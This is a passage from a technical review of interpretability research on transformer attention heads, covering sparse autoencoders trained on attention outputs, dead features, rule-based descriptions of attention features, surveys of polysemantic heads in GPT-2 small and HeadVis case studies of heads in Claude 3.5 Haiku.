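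This supports the scores more than the paths. UNPACK divides a head's credit among earlier components using their contributions to the score of one key at a time, so a component that raises all the scores equally can still receive credit. The paths identify which components wrote a query or key, but not what property of the text those components had detected. The smallest units of a path are whole heads and MLP layers, so UNPACK would name the same head whether it did one job or several.

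## Dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention heads

One head may do several jobs, so Kissane and colleagues looked for units smaller than a head. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers so that each feature would represent one kind of information gathered by the layer, regardless of which heads gathered it.

### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

At position $t$, head $k$ averages the value vectors of the positions it attends to:

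$$z_k = \sum_{s \le t} A^{k}_{ts}\, W_V^{k}\, x_s$$

In GPT-2 small, each head produces a vector of 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues join the vectors from all 12 heads in a layer into one vector of 768 numbers, $z_{cat}$, and train a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct it.

If several heads each carried part of a feature, training a separate SAE for each head would recover only fragments of it, or miss it altogether if each part were too weak to be learned. An SAE trained on the heads' concatenated outputs can represent such a feature with one direction that spans several heads.

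The joined vector comes just before the output matrix $W_O$. Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features after $W_O$, because the layer's final output is a linear function of $z_{cat}$. But multiplying by $W_O$ adds the heads' contributions together, and it's then no longer possible to tell from a feature's direction which heads it came from. (The two choices aren't quite equivalent in training. $W_O$ shrinks some directions far more than others, and an SAE trained before it has to reconstruct them all.)

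### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

A feature direction $d_i$ can be cut into one slice per head, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}$ and so on. The head attribution score is each slice's share of their total length:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

This score uses only the dictionary's weights, so it is the same for every text. Direct feature attribution (DFA) measures what happened on a particular text. The SAE calculates a feature's activation by multiplying $z_{cat}$ by an encoder vector $w_i$, adding a bias and setting any negative result to zero. Before the bias, the result is a sum over heads, and each head's part is a sum over the positions it attended to:

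$$w_i^\top z_{cat} = \sum_k w_{i,k}^\top z_k = \sum_k \sum_{s \le t} A^{k}_{ts}\; w_{i,k}^\top W_V^{k}\, x_s$$

For example, suppose a layer has three heads that can attend only to "Which" and "colour", and a feature has decoder slices of length 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. In the last columns, each product is an attention weight times the contribution the token would make if it received all the attention.

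| Head | Head attribution | From "Which" | From "colour" | DFA by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.75 × 4.2 = 3.15 | 0.25 × −0.6 = −0.15 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × −1.0 = −0.5 | −0.4 |
| **DFA by source** | | **3.65** | **−0.85** | **2.8** |

Heads 1 and 2 have the same head attribution, but on this text nearly all of the activation comes from head 1, which gets its information from "Which". Kissane and colleagues describe head attribution as a proxy for how strongly each head writes the feature. It doesn't account for how much each head contributes in practice or how strongly $W_O$ passes each slice on to the residual stream. They still found it useful for surveying all 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

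### How good the dictionaries are

Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small, most of them with 24,576 features. They also trained one for a middle layer of Gemma-2B, a first-generation Gemma model (not the later Gemma 2 2B), and one for the second layer of GELU-2L, a small two-layer model. These are the results for some of the layers:

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
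|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, L0 ranged from 3 to 21, and the share of loss recovered ranged from 76% to 99%. On average, the raters judged about 80% of the sampled features interpretable. The Gemma-2B dictionary used far more features at a time but recovered less of the loss than any of the GPT-2 dictionaries. Model size may not be the only reason, because the Gemma dictionary also had a different training objective and fewer features.

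The interpretability figures have wide intervals because they rest on 30 features per layer. Two of the paper's authors rated the features, looking for a clear pattern in the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly and in a sample of weaker activations. They applied a fairly strict standard, but they knew what kinds of feature they hoped to find. They excluded dead features, defined as those that didn't fire once in 100,000 inputs, so the 80% is a share of the remaining features, not of the whole dictionary.

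Loss recovered makes the reconstructions look better than they are because Kissane and colleagues use a baseline that sets the layer's output to zero. This also removes the average value that later layers may rely on. In the earlier example, the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction and 4.0 with zeros, so the SAE recovers 80%. If the loss is 3.3 when the layer's output is replaced with its average, the average recovers 70%, though it contains no information about the text. With the average as the baseline, the SAE recovers only a third.

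Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may be too harsh a baseline and say they chose it to match earlier work. This baseline also prevents fair comparisons between different parts of a model, since zeroing the residual stream does much more damage than zeroing one attention layer. Kissane and colleagues recommend reporting the raw losses as well.

### Feature families and the "board" feature

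Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features predict that a particular token comes next because it followed the current token earlier. Local context features stay active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features can stay active for almost a whole text, for example one about pets.

Further feature families in GPT-2 small match heads known from other work. One feature fires when "17" should follow "16", and its decoder weights point to a head known for continuing sequences. Features that predict a name from earlier in the text point to two of the Name Movers, and features that suppress a repeated word point to L10H7, the copy-suppression head. A less expected feature completes phrases like "two and a half". This seems to require checking two adjacent tokens together, which Kissane and colleagues would have expected an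 MLP layer to do.

Kissane and colleagues tested the "board" feature, from the second layer of GELU-2L, most thoroughly. It fires on any token that "board" has followed earlier in the text, such as "black" when "blackboard" has already appeared. To test the feature's specificity, they wrote a simple program to detect this pattern and compared its output with the feature's activations. Strong activations almost always coincided with the pattern, but many weak ones didn't. Some of the weak ones were loose cases of the pattern that the program missed. Others may have occurred because the dictionary was too small, since the SAE had about 16,000 features and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

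The sensitivity test checked for the opposite error, where the pattern is present but the feature is inactive. The program found 68 such cases in a million tokens. Kissane and colleagues read all 68 and concluded that "board" should not have been predicted in any of them, often because another token was a stronger candidate for induction. This is a reasonable defence of the feature, but it also means that the label is incomplete, because the feature depends on what else is in the text. A list of texts that activate the feature won't reveal that dependence.

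They also ruled out two simpler explanations. On random repeated tokens, the feature fired only where "board" was the next token to be repeated, so it isn't a general induction feature. It also doesn't fire every time the model expects "board". It did not fire after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it did when the sentence had already mentioned a chalkboard.

The feature's causes and effects fit the label too. One induction head explained 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. For activations above 5, earlier "board" tokens explained more than 99.9%. When Kissane and colleagues removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

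In the same dictionary, 586 features, about 5% of the live ones, had a head attribution of at least 60% to that induction head. Of these, 450 each behaved like an induction feature for a particular token, compared with 3 of 500 features with little attribution to the head. If larger models have many families with one feature per token, their dictionaries may have to be extremely large.

In the joint dictionary, three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance in the activation of a feature for questions that begin with "Which". Together they mostly moved information from the word "Which", and the feature raised the logit of the question mark. A separate SAE for each head could have split this feature into three, which is one reason to use a joint dictionary. But the result doesn't establish attention superposition, because each head could do the complete job on its own. The SAE's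 sparsity penalty also favors merging outputs that usually occur together, since it penalizes one active feature less than three.

### Tests on the indirect object circuit

The IOI study did not establish what the "position signal" in its circuit was. Kissane and colleagues found three features in the layer 5 dictionary whose removal clearly reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object. All three activate on a repeated name, and their activation depends on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

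To check this without the dictionary, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its average logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. Another set only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model retained 43%. So the signal depends on where the name stood in the pair, rather than on its absolute or relative position. Franco and colleagues used a different method to find a "second item in a parallel pair" signal, which looks closely related.

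This success came from the layers where the reconstructions worked best. Replacing the output of any one of layers 1 to 6 with its SAE reconstruction left the average logit difference roughly unchanged. The difference fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the last three layers, but the model's overall predictions also changed considerably, so Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries lack features for the Negative Name Movers. They couldn't trace the whole circuit with features.

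Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the same task to test SAEs against known answers. They describe each prompt by its indirect object, its subject and the order of the two names. From these labels they build a supervised dictionary, with one feature for each possible value. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary", for example, is

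$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}) - \text{mean}(a)$$

where $a$ is the activation at some point in the circuit, such as a head's output. To reconstruct an activation, they add the features for its three values to the overall mean. To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, they subtract one feature and add another. The model then predicted the same token as it did with the activation from a real "Anna" prompt in over 80% of cases, and edits to the other two attributes did as well. This shows that a good dictionary for the task exists, which gives SAEs a fair standard to meet.

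They then trained an SAE at each location in the circuit, either on IOI prompts or on general web text. Each SAE covers a single location, not the joined outputs of a layer. For the editing test, an algorithm chose which of the SAE's features to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to the other prompt's activation. The algorithm's choice doesn't depend on what the features mean, so an SAE can pass even if its features don't match the three labels.

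Changing up to six features in the SAEs trained on IOI prompts could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The results for the subject were mostly too close to those of making no edit to interpret. In the SAEs trained on web text, a significant effect often required changing 32 or more features, which replaced most of the activation. These SAEs did no better than ones that Makelov and colleagues trained on IOI prompts with feature directions fixed at random.

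Yet the SAEs trained on web text had many features that matched meaningful properties of the prompts, such as a particular name in a particular position. So a feature can have a sensible label without giving much control over the model. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and prompts like these are a tiny part of web text, so better SAEs might give more control. On general text, most of their web-text SAEs recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces the outputs with their average rather than with zeros.

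The study also found two ways SAEs miss known variables. In the queries of the Name Mover L10H0, both names affect the model's output about equally, but the SAEs learned many features for indirect objects and few for subjects. The features for indirect objects are slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them in the activations, the SAEs learned more features for subjects. SAEs also split a variable with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many features with no clear meaning.

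### Dead features and low-dimensional outputs

Dead features are particularly common in dictionaries trained on attention outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this time after $W_O$, and counted the features that never fired in 10 million tokens:

| Layer | Attention output, L0 = 32 | Attention output, L0 = 128 | Residual stream, L0 = 32 | Residual stream, L0 = 128 |
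|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 57% | 7% | 0% |
| 15 | 80% | 26% | 46% | 0.1% |
| 23 | 70% | 39% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

They link this to the small number of directions in which attention outputs vary. To measure that number, they calculate the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a large table of activations, divide each by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and define the effective rank as

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

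Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give only 1.4. In layer 15 of Llama, the effective rank was about 2,500 for attention outputs and 3,600 for the residual stream, out of 4,096 dimensions. Across models, attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams. There are exceptions, such as a middle layer of Qwen3-4B where the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output.

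Much of the compression happens in $W_O$. The heads' outputs also overlap in the residual stream, so together they span fewer dimensions than the heads have in total. Wang, Ge and colleagues connect this overlap to attention superposition, but heads with separate functions could also write into overlapping subspaces.

A random feature direction in 4,096 dimensions lies mostly where attention outputs hardly vary. It responds weakly to every input, so a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features at each token, may never select it. A feature that is never selected gets no gradient, so training can't improve its direction. Wang, Ge and colleagues address this with Active Subspace Initialization, which projects the starting directions onto the 768 directions in which the activations vary most.

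With 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, this reduced the average number of dead features in layer 15 from 16,144 to 4. It worked less well in layer 7, where the number fell from 25,836 to 5,308. With a million features, it wasn't enough on its own, but combining it with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only the parameters that received a gradient, reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

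Reviving dead features improved the reconstructions only modestly. In layer 15, the normalised error fell from 0.334 to 0.317 as nearly half the dictionary's features became active again. An older method, which adds a training term to make dead features reconstruct what the others miss, left 55 features dead and gave an error of 0.322. At the largest sizes, it left fewer dead features than the new initialisation alone but had a higher error, so a dictionary with fewer dead features is not necessarily better.

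Wang, Ge and colleagues say that the causal link between low rank and dead features is unresolved. Their counts suggest that rank isn't the only factor. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but at an L0 of 32, 46% of features were dead for layer 15 and 0.3% for layer 23.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identify a different cause. If some dimensions have a large, nearly constant value, the average activation $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it. A feature's input before the threshold is

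$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (x - \mu)$$

If the constant first term is negative enough, no input can make the feature fire. They predict that a share $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of features starts out dead for this reason, firing on none of 100,000 inputs. Here $\gamma$ is the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted share is one feature in 100,000 when $\gamma$ is 1, but about 39% when $\gamma$ is 15, which is roughly the $\gamma$ they found for the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the mean before training removes the problem.

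This cause may matter little for attention outputs in language models, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. But their work gives separate support for the low-rank explanation. In some layers, mainly of protein and genomic models, features stayed dead even after they subtracted the mean, because most of the variation lay in a few directions. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction brought those features back. This is better evidence than a correlation between rank and dead features because it changes the suspected cause directly, though it comes from other kinds of model.

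### Describing features as rules

Like the earlier attribution graphs, DFA takes the attention weights as given, so even a perfect dictionary of outputs wouldn't explain them. Researchers can use it to trace the "board" feature to an earlier "board", but they know why the head attended there only because they had already explained induction using other methods. Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation.

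Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to supply the missing part. They write a head's output features as functions of the features in the residual stream that the head reads. For an output feature with encoder vector $u$, they define two scores:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

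The value score measures how much attending to key feature $k$ activates the output feature. The attention score is the weight between a query feature and a key feature in the expansion of the head's score, without the scale factor. Friedman and colleagues combine the two scores into three kinds of rule.

A skip-gram rule applies when its value score and attention score are both high. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small fires on "then" after an earlier "If". Its best pair, which explains most of what the feature does, has the key "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the query "then", with an attention score of 0.132.

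An absence rule applies when a key feature attracts attention but doesn't activate the output feature. For example, another feature usually fires on "com" at the end of a web address, but not when "twitter" appears in the text:

| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is almost zero, so the token barely opposes the feature directly. It suppresses the feature by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and miss the exception.

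In a counting rule, the activation depends on how often something appears. Suppose the exponential of a head's score is 9 for the first token of a text, 1 for each "games" and close to zero for everything else. One "games" then receives 10% of the attention, and three together receive 25%. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that tends to be more active when "games" appears repeatedly, but they isolated only a few examples of this kind.

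To extract rules automatically, they trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each head of GPT-2 small and took the input features from an existing residual-stream SAE with 24,576. Each output feature therefore has about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features. They kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each key, then ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much each pair affects the output feature on sample texts. They predict that the output feature will fire if the current token activates the query feature of any chosen pair and the same or an earlier token activates that pair's key feature.

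About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The approximation got worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Ranking pairs by their effect on sample texts found more of the true activations with fewer rules than ranking by weights, but produced more false alarms.

The test was fairly easy. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the negative examples were random texts that didn't activate it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that few random texts would resemble the positive ones closely enough to expose a rule that is too broad. They also scored precision as perfect whenever a set of rules predicted no activations, which favours very short lists. A list of 100 rules is a poor summary unless the rules have something in common, as they do for a feature about vehicles, whose keys include "vehicle", "vehicles" and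 "truck".

It isn't clear how common absence rules are. Friedman and colleagues report in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have a distracting key, and in another that over a third do. They also report that a majority of features have one overall. The search may find some of these keys by chance, because it looks through thousands of features for any that attracts more attention than the main key and has a negative value score. An intervention in the first layer provides better evidence. When the researchers added a distracting token to the start of texts that fit a skip-gram rule, the average activation fell, and each extra copy lowered it further. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that fit a skip-gram rule contained such a distractor.

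The method has trouble when a head's reason for attending to a token differs from the information it moves. If a head attends to the previous token and outputs whether it is an adjective, position determines the attention and the word's meaning determines the value. A search that starts from high value scores can miss the positional part. The rules also allow only one feature per token, whereas an attention score sums contributions from many pairs of features. A head might match "then" with "If" but attend less when the two are far apart, and no single pair could express both the match and the effect of distance. In later layers, earlier attention and MLP layers produce the input features, so a rule that uses those features still needs an explanation of each one.

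Friedman and colleagues also gave up the joint dictionary and trained one SAE per head. This keeps the algebra manageable because each output feature then depends on a single attention pattern. But a feature that draws on three heads, like the one for questions beginning with "Which", would appear as several partial features with separate rules. The researchers left for future work the question of how features from single heads combine.

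## Surveys of what single heads do, and experiments that check them

Researchers can also use a dictionary trained on a whole layer to study that layer's heads one at a time. Every feature has an attribution score for each head, so they can pick a head and list the features that depend on it most. Kissane and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, one reviewer examined the ten features with the highest attribution and judged whether they had a common theme.

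### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

The ten features were all closely related for only 14 heads:

| What the ten features had in common | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One theme | 14 | 9.7% |
| One theme, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two themes | 4 | 2.8% |
| None of these | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. If so, naming a head after one task usually leaves out much of what it does.

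The 14 heads that may each do only one job include an induction head (L6H9), a previous-token head (L4H11) and L8H1, which copies prepositions from earlier in the text. Many heads in layers 0 to 3 had features for particular words or pairs of words. The six highest-ranked features of L0H1, for example, were all variants of "of". The middle layers had more features for grammar and meaning, such as phrases that give a reason (L7H9) or constructions like "either A or B" (L8H5). Features in the last layer mostly concerned small grammatical adjustments.

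The survey also recovered several known roles. For example, eight of the ten features of L3H0 concerned repeated tokens, and Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a Duplicate Token Head. So the rankings reflect real behaviour, at least where a head's role is distinctive.

### How much the 90% depends on the method

Kissane and colleagues treat their estimate of the share of heads with more than one job as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature in a head's top ten shows that it has more than one job, while ten related features are only weak evidence of a single job, since features for another job may rank lower. This reasoning works if the reviewer recognises every common theme. But they acknowledge that the reviewer may have missed some, in which case the true share could be below 90%.

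The estimate also depends a lot on how broad a job can be. All ten features of L5H10 respond to what the text is about and raise the logits of related tokens. The reviewer counted this as several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say L5H10 could plausibly be a general "context" head with one job. The reviewer was more lenient with the Name Mover L9H9, listing it as a candidate for a single job although it does some induction as well as copying mostly names. Counting the eight heads that have one or two exceptions as single-job heads would lower the estimate to 85%.

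The dictionary itself may split one job into many features, as Luger and colleagues point out for copying and succession. Each SAE feature writes in one fixed direction, but a head that copies tokens has to write in a different direction for each token. The split does little harm when the features' common rule is obvious, as it was for the hundreds of single-token induction features in GELU-2L, but if the rule is harder to see, ten features that follow it could look like ten unrelated jobs.

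Uninterpretable features are another possible source of error. When Kissane and colleagues rated random features, they found about 80% of them interpretable. If every head had only one job, and each feature had an independent 20% chance of being uninterpretable, all ten features would be interpretable for only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the heads, which is close to the 9.7% in the survey. The small number of perfect scores is therefore weak evidence that the other heads have several jobs.

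The heads with one or two exceptions are more informative. On the same assumptions, the share of heads with at most two unreadable features would be

$$\sum_{m=0}^{2} \binom{10}{m}\, 0.2^m\, 0.8^{10-m} \approx 0.68$$

Using each layer's own rate instead of 80% gives about 65%, but in the survey only 15% of heads had at most two features that didn't fit. Random unreadable features can't easily explain a gap that large, although common rules that the reviewer overlooked could.

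The ranking also ignores how often a feature fires and how much it affects the model's predictions. A rare feature that depends almost entirely on one head will outrank a common feature that the head shares with two others. So the survey lists what each head does nearly alone, which may not be what the head does most. The survey also covers very little of the dictionary, which has about 2,000 features per head in a typical layer. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their survey misses any behaviour that relies on several heads together.

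McDougall and colleagues used a different standard for L10H7, the copy-suppression head. They looked for one role that accounts for most of the head's effect across ordinary text. A head could meet that standard and still have a few unrelated features in its top ten. So even if 90% of heads have more than one job, many of them may still have one main job. The survey didn't measure how much each job contributes to a head's overall effect, so it doesn't show how many do.

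### Two jobs in one head

The features of L10H2 suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses. In the digit task, the model has to repeat a digit from earlier in the prompt, such as the "8" in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". In the address task, it has to continue an address like "pic.twitter.com/" with a plausible string of characters.

Kissane and colleagues checked this without the dictionary. They wrote a set of prompts for each task, ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time, and measured how much the loss increased. Ablating L10H2 increased the loss the most on both tasks.

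The two tasks are hard to describe as one job, because the model can copy the digit from the prompt but usually can't copy the characters of a new web address. This is good evidence that L10H2 has at least two jobs, but weaker support for the 90%, since it covers only one head, whose jobs differ unusually clearly. The comparison also covered only layer 10, so heads in other layers may matter more for either task.

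Researchers had found similar cases before the survey. Successor heads predict the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and appear to use similar number features in different models. One successor head in a Pythia model also had other roles. Kissane and colleagues cite the work on successor heads as evidence that heads are often polysemantic.

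Another example is a head in a small, four-layer attention-only model that acted as an induction head in some parts of a prompt and attended to recent tokens in others. When researchers forced it to attend only to the start of the text, the model did worse on prompts written to test each role. These examples show that polysemantic heads can be found outside GPT-2 small and without SAEs. But the heads weren't chosen at random, so we can't infer from them how common such heads are.

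### Two induction heads that look redundant

A model can also have several heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5, and it was unclear why it had both. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the top features of L5H1 fired when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier part of the text. In the sequence A B C … A B, for example, both A and B match, so the next token should be C. The top features of L5H5 seemed to require only the match on B.

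They tested this in four ways without using the dictionary. The first two use the induction score, the average attention to the token that should come next by induction.

| Test | L5H1 | L5H5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score on random tokens, as the match grows from one token to two or more | rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 | already about 0.7 with one token |
| Induction score on real text, after the researchers shorten a long match to one token | falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | remains at 0.43 |
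| Direct effect on the correct token's logit, as the match grows | rises sharply | stays roughly constant |
| Cases of strong attention in a sample of training text | mostly long matches | mostly one-token matches |

The test on real text is the most convincing because it changes only one token in each example. It replaces the second A with a random token, so B still matches but the token before it doesn't. With this change, L5H1 almost stopped attending to C, while L5H5 still attended to it.

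The usual test for induction heads could easily miss this difference. It repeats a whole sequence of random tokens, so after the first token or two of the repeat, every match is long. Both heads then attend to the expected token and look redundant. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the length of the match.

Kissane and colleagues didn't work out how L5H1 requires a longer match. Its attention score may add a contribution from each matching token, with a single contribution not being enough to draw attention away from the head's default position. Not every model divides the work this way. In an earlier study of a two-layer model, both induction heads examined performed long-prefix induction.

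Studying heads individually worked here. The dictionary suggested the difference, but ordinary attention patterns were enough to confirm it once the prompts varied the right property. The heads still overlap on long matches, so ablating L5H1 on those matches might understate what it normally contributes, because L5H5 could partly compensate.

### What the position signal adds to the indirect object circuit

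As the dictionary tests showed, the position signal in the indirect object circuit depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Besides "alongside", Kissane and colleagues tried five other replacements for "and", each time patching in activations from the altered prompts:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
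| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

"Alongside" is close to the average, so the original result wasn't due to an unusual choice of word. But the signal probably doesn't depend on "and" alone. "Plus", which joins two names as equals much as "and" does, preserved the most. Kissane and colleagues also found a related feature in layer 3 that responds to both "or" and "and". This would fit Franco and colleagues' description, "second item in a parallel pair", though six replacements are too few to be sure.

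All the percentages are relative to setting the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 to zero at the second mention of the subject. This removes everything the layers contribute there, not just the position signal, so the percentages don't measure how much of that signal survives. Activations from an "alongside" prompt also restore some of the other information, which could account for part of the 44%.

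The signal could come from the token that an induction head attends to. At the second "John", the head attends to the token that followed the first "John". That token is "and" if "John" was the first of the two names, or a word like "went" if it was the second. The head does induction in both cases, but it can write something different in each, and a label based on its attention rule would not show that difference.

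Kissane and colleagues then followed the signal from layer 5 through the S-Inhibition head L8H6 to the Name Mover L9H9. They expanded this path's contribution to L9H9's attention score into pairs of features, looking at the score for the second name in the sentence. The query-side features described where the repeated name had appeared, and the key-side features fired on names that follow "and". The effect depended on the order of the names:

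| Prompt | Query-side feature | Effect on L9H9's score for the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John gave" | repeated name came after "and" | lowers the score for "John" |
| "John and Mary … John gave" | repeated name came before "and" | raises the score for "Mary" |

Wang and colleagues' label, S-Inhibition Head, fits only the prompts where the subject comes second. When the subject comes first, L8H6 also helps direct attention towards the indirect object. Wang and colleagues correctly identified which heads were involved and how they were connected. The features also show what the heads communicate, and that the same connection can raise or lower the score for the second name.

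Eight readable feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the score over 100 prompts, while all the terms with a reconstruction error together explained about 15%. The analysis covers only one path and the score for the second name. A full explanation of L9H9's preference would also need the score for the first name.

### Examining heads over broad text with HeadVis

In the indirect object experiments, researchers started from a task and looked for the heads responsible for it. HeadVis, a tool that Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, lets researchers start from a head instead and see how it behaves on all kinds of text. Their four case studies are all of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also published an online demonstration for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, but no case study of its heads.

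A researcher usually starts with a head that has an extreme value on some measure, such as the induction score, and reads the texts on which it is most active. HeadVis also runs principal component analysis on the head's queries, keys and outputs to find the directions in which each set of vectors varies most. If the vectors form separate clusters along those directions, the head may do more than one job. For any two tokens, HeadVis can then list the features that contributed to the attention score and those that determined what the head moved.

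Luger and colleagues use the clusters only to generate hypotheses. The directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score, and some jobs may separate only in directions the plot leaves out.

The first example is a head that seems to do induction on rhymes. In one poem it attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". This can't be ordinary induction, since "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads in Haiku match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". The features show one rule where a list of matching tokens might suggest many unrelated jobs.

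The line-width head in an early layer gives the clearest evidence of polysemanticity. Earlier research had found that it helps the model work out how long a line of text is. Over broad text, Luger and colleagues found three behaviours:

- From a line break, it attends to a previous line break, which is the behaviour already known.
- In a year that the tokenizer splits in two, such as 1776, it attends from "776" to "1".
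- In a long word that the tokenizer splits, such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

The queries, keys and outputs for these behaviours formed distinct clusters, and few of the texts examined fell outside the three groups. The researchers are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated things. They haven't run a stronger test, which would be to build a separate head for each behaviour and check that the three together reproduce the original.

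A head's behaviour can be narrower than its label suggests, even when the behaviour is easy to see. The features for years suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs on individual examples had revealed this cutoff.

Kamath and colleagues had studied the answer-selection head on multiple-choice questions. On broad text, it was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. It seemed to do the same job in all of these cases, since the PCA plot showed one continuous cloud and the head always copied the content of the token it attended to. Its queries seemed to match content that the model had already marked as relevant. The features differed completely between the cases, so a reviewer reading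 a short list of them could easily have counted several jobs.

To test whether the cases were related, Luger and colleagues looked for features that became similar to the "correct answer" feature after passing through the head's key weights. The closest ones were other markers of relevant content. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. The queries showed the same pattern. By contrast, when they repeated the test with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest matches were all about years.

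The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a few examples, and their description of the job isn't precise enough to test on new ones. A description as loose as "finds relevant content" could fit many unrelated behaviours.

These cases are evidence that polysemantic heads exist, but they make the 90% estimate less certain. The line-width head has the kind of unrelated jobs the GPT-2 survey was meant to find. The answer-selection head may have only one job, which a survey of features could count as several. The researchers chose these heads rather than sampling them, and Haiku may differ from GPT-2 small, so the cases don't provide a better percentage. In both heads, the original task revealed only part of the behaviour, so a label taken from one task can mislead even if the head has a single job.

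For the fourth head, it isn't clear how to count. It attends mostly between names of places and people, and seems to pick out items that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a certain country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Picking a city at random would give 20%.

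The head's weights produce this behaviour. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key weights are applied and the averages over countries and cities are subtracted, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives lower scores to the country's own cities. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

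The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the examples weren't about places, and others had no obvious odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature at the position of "a".

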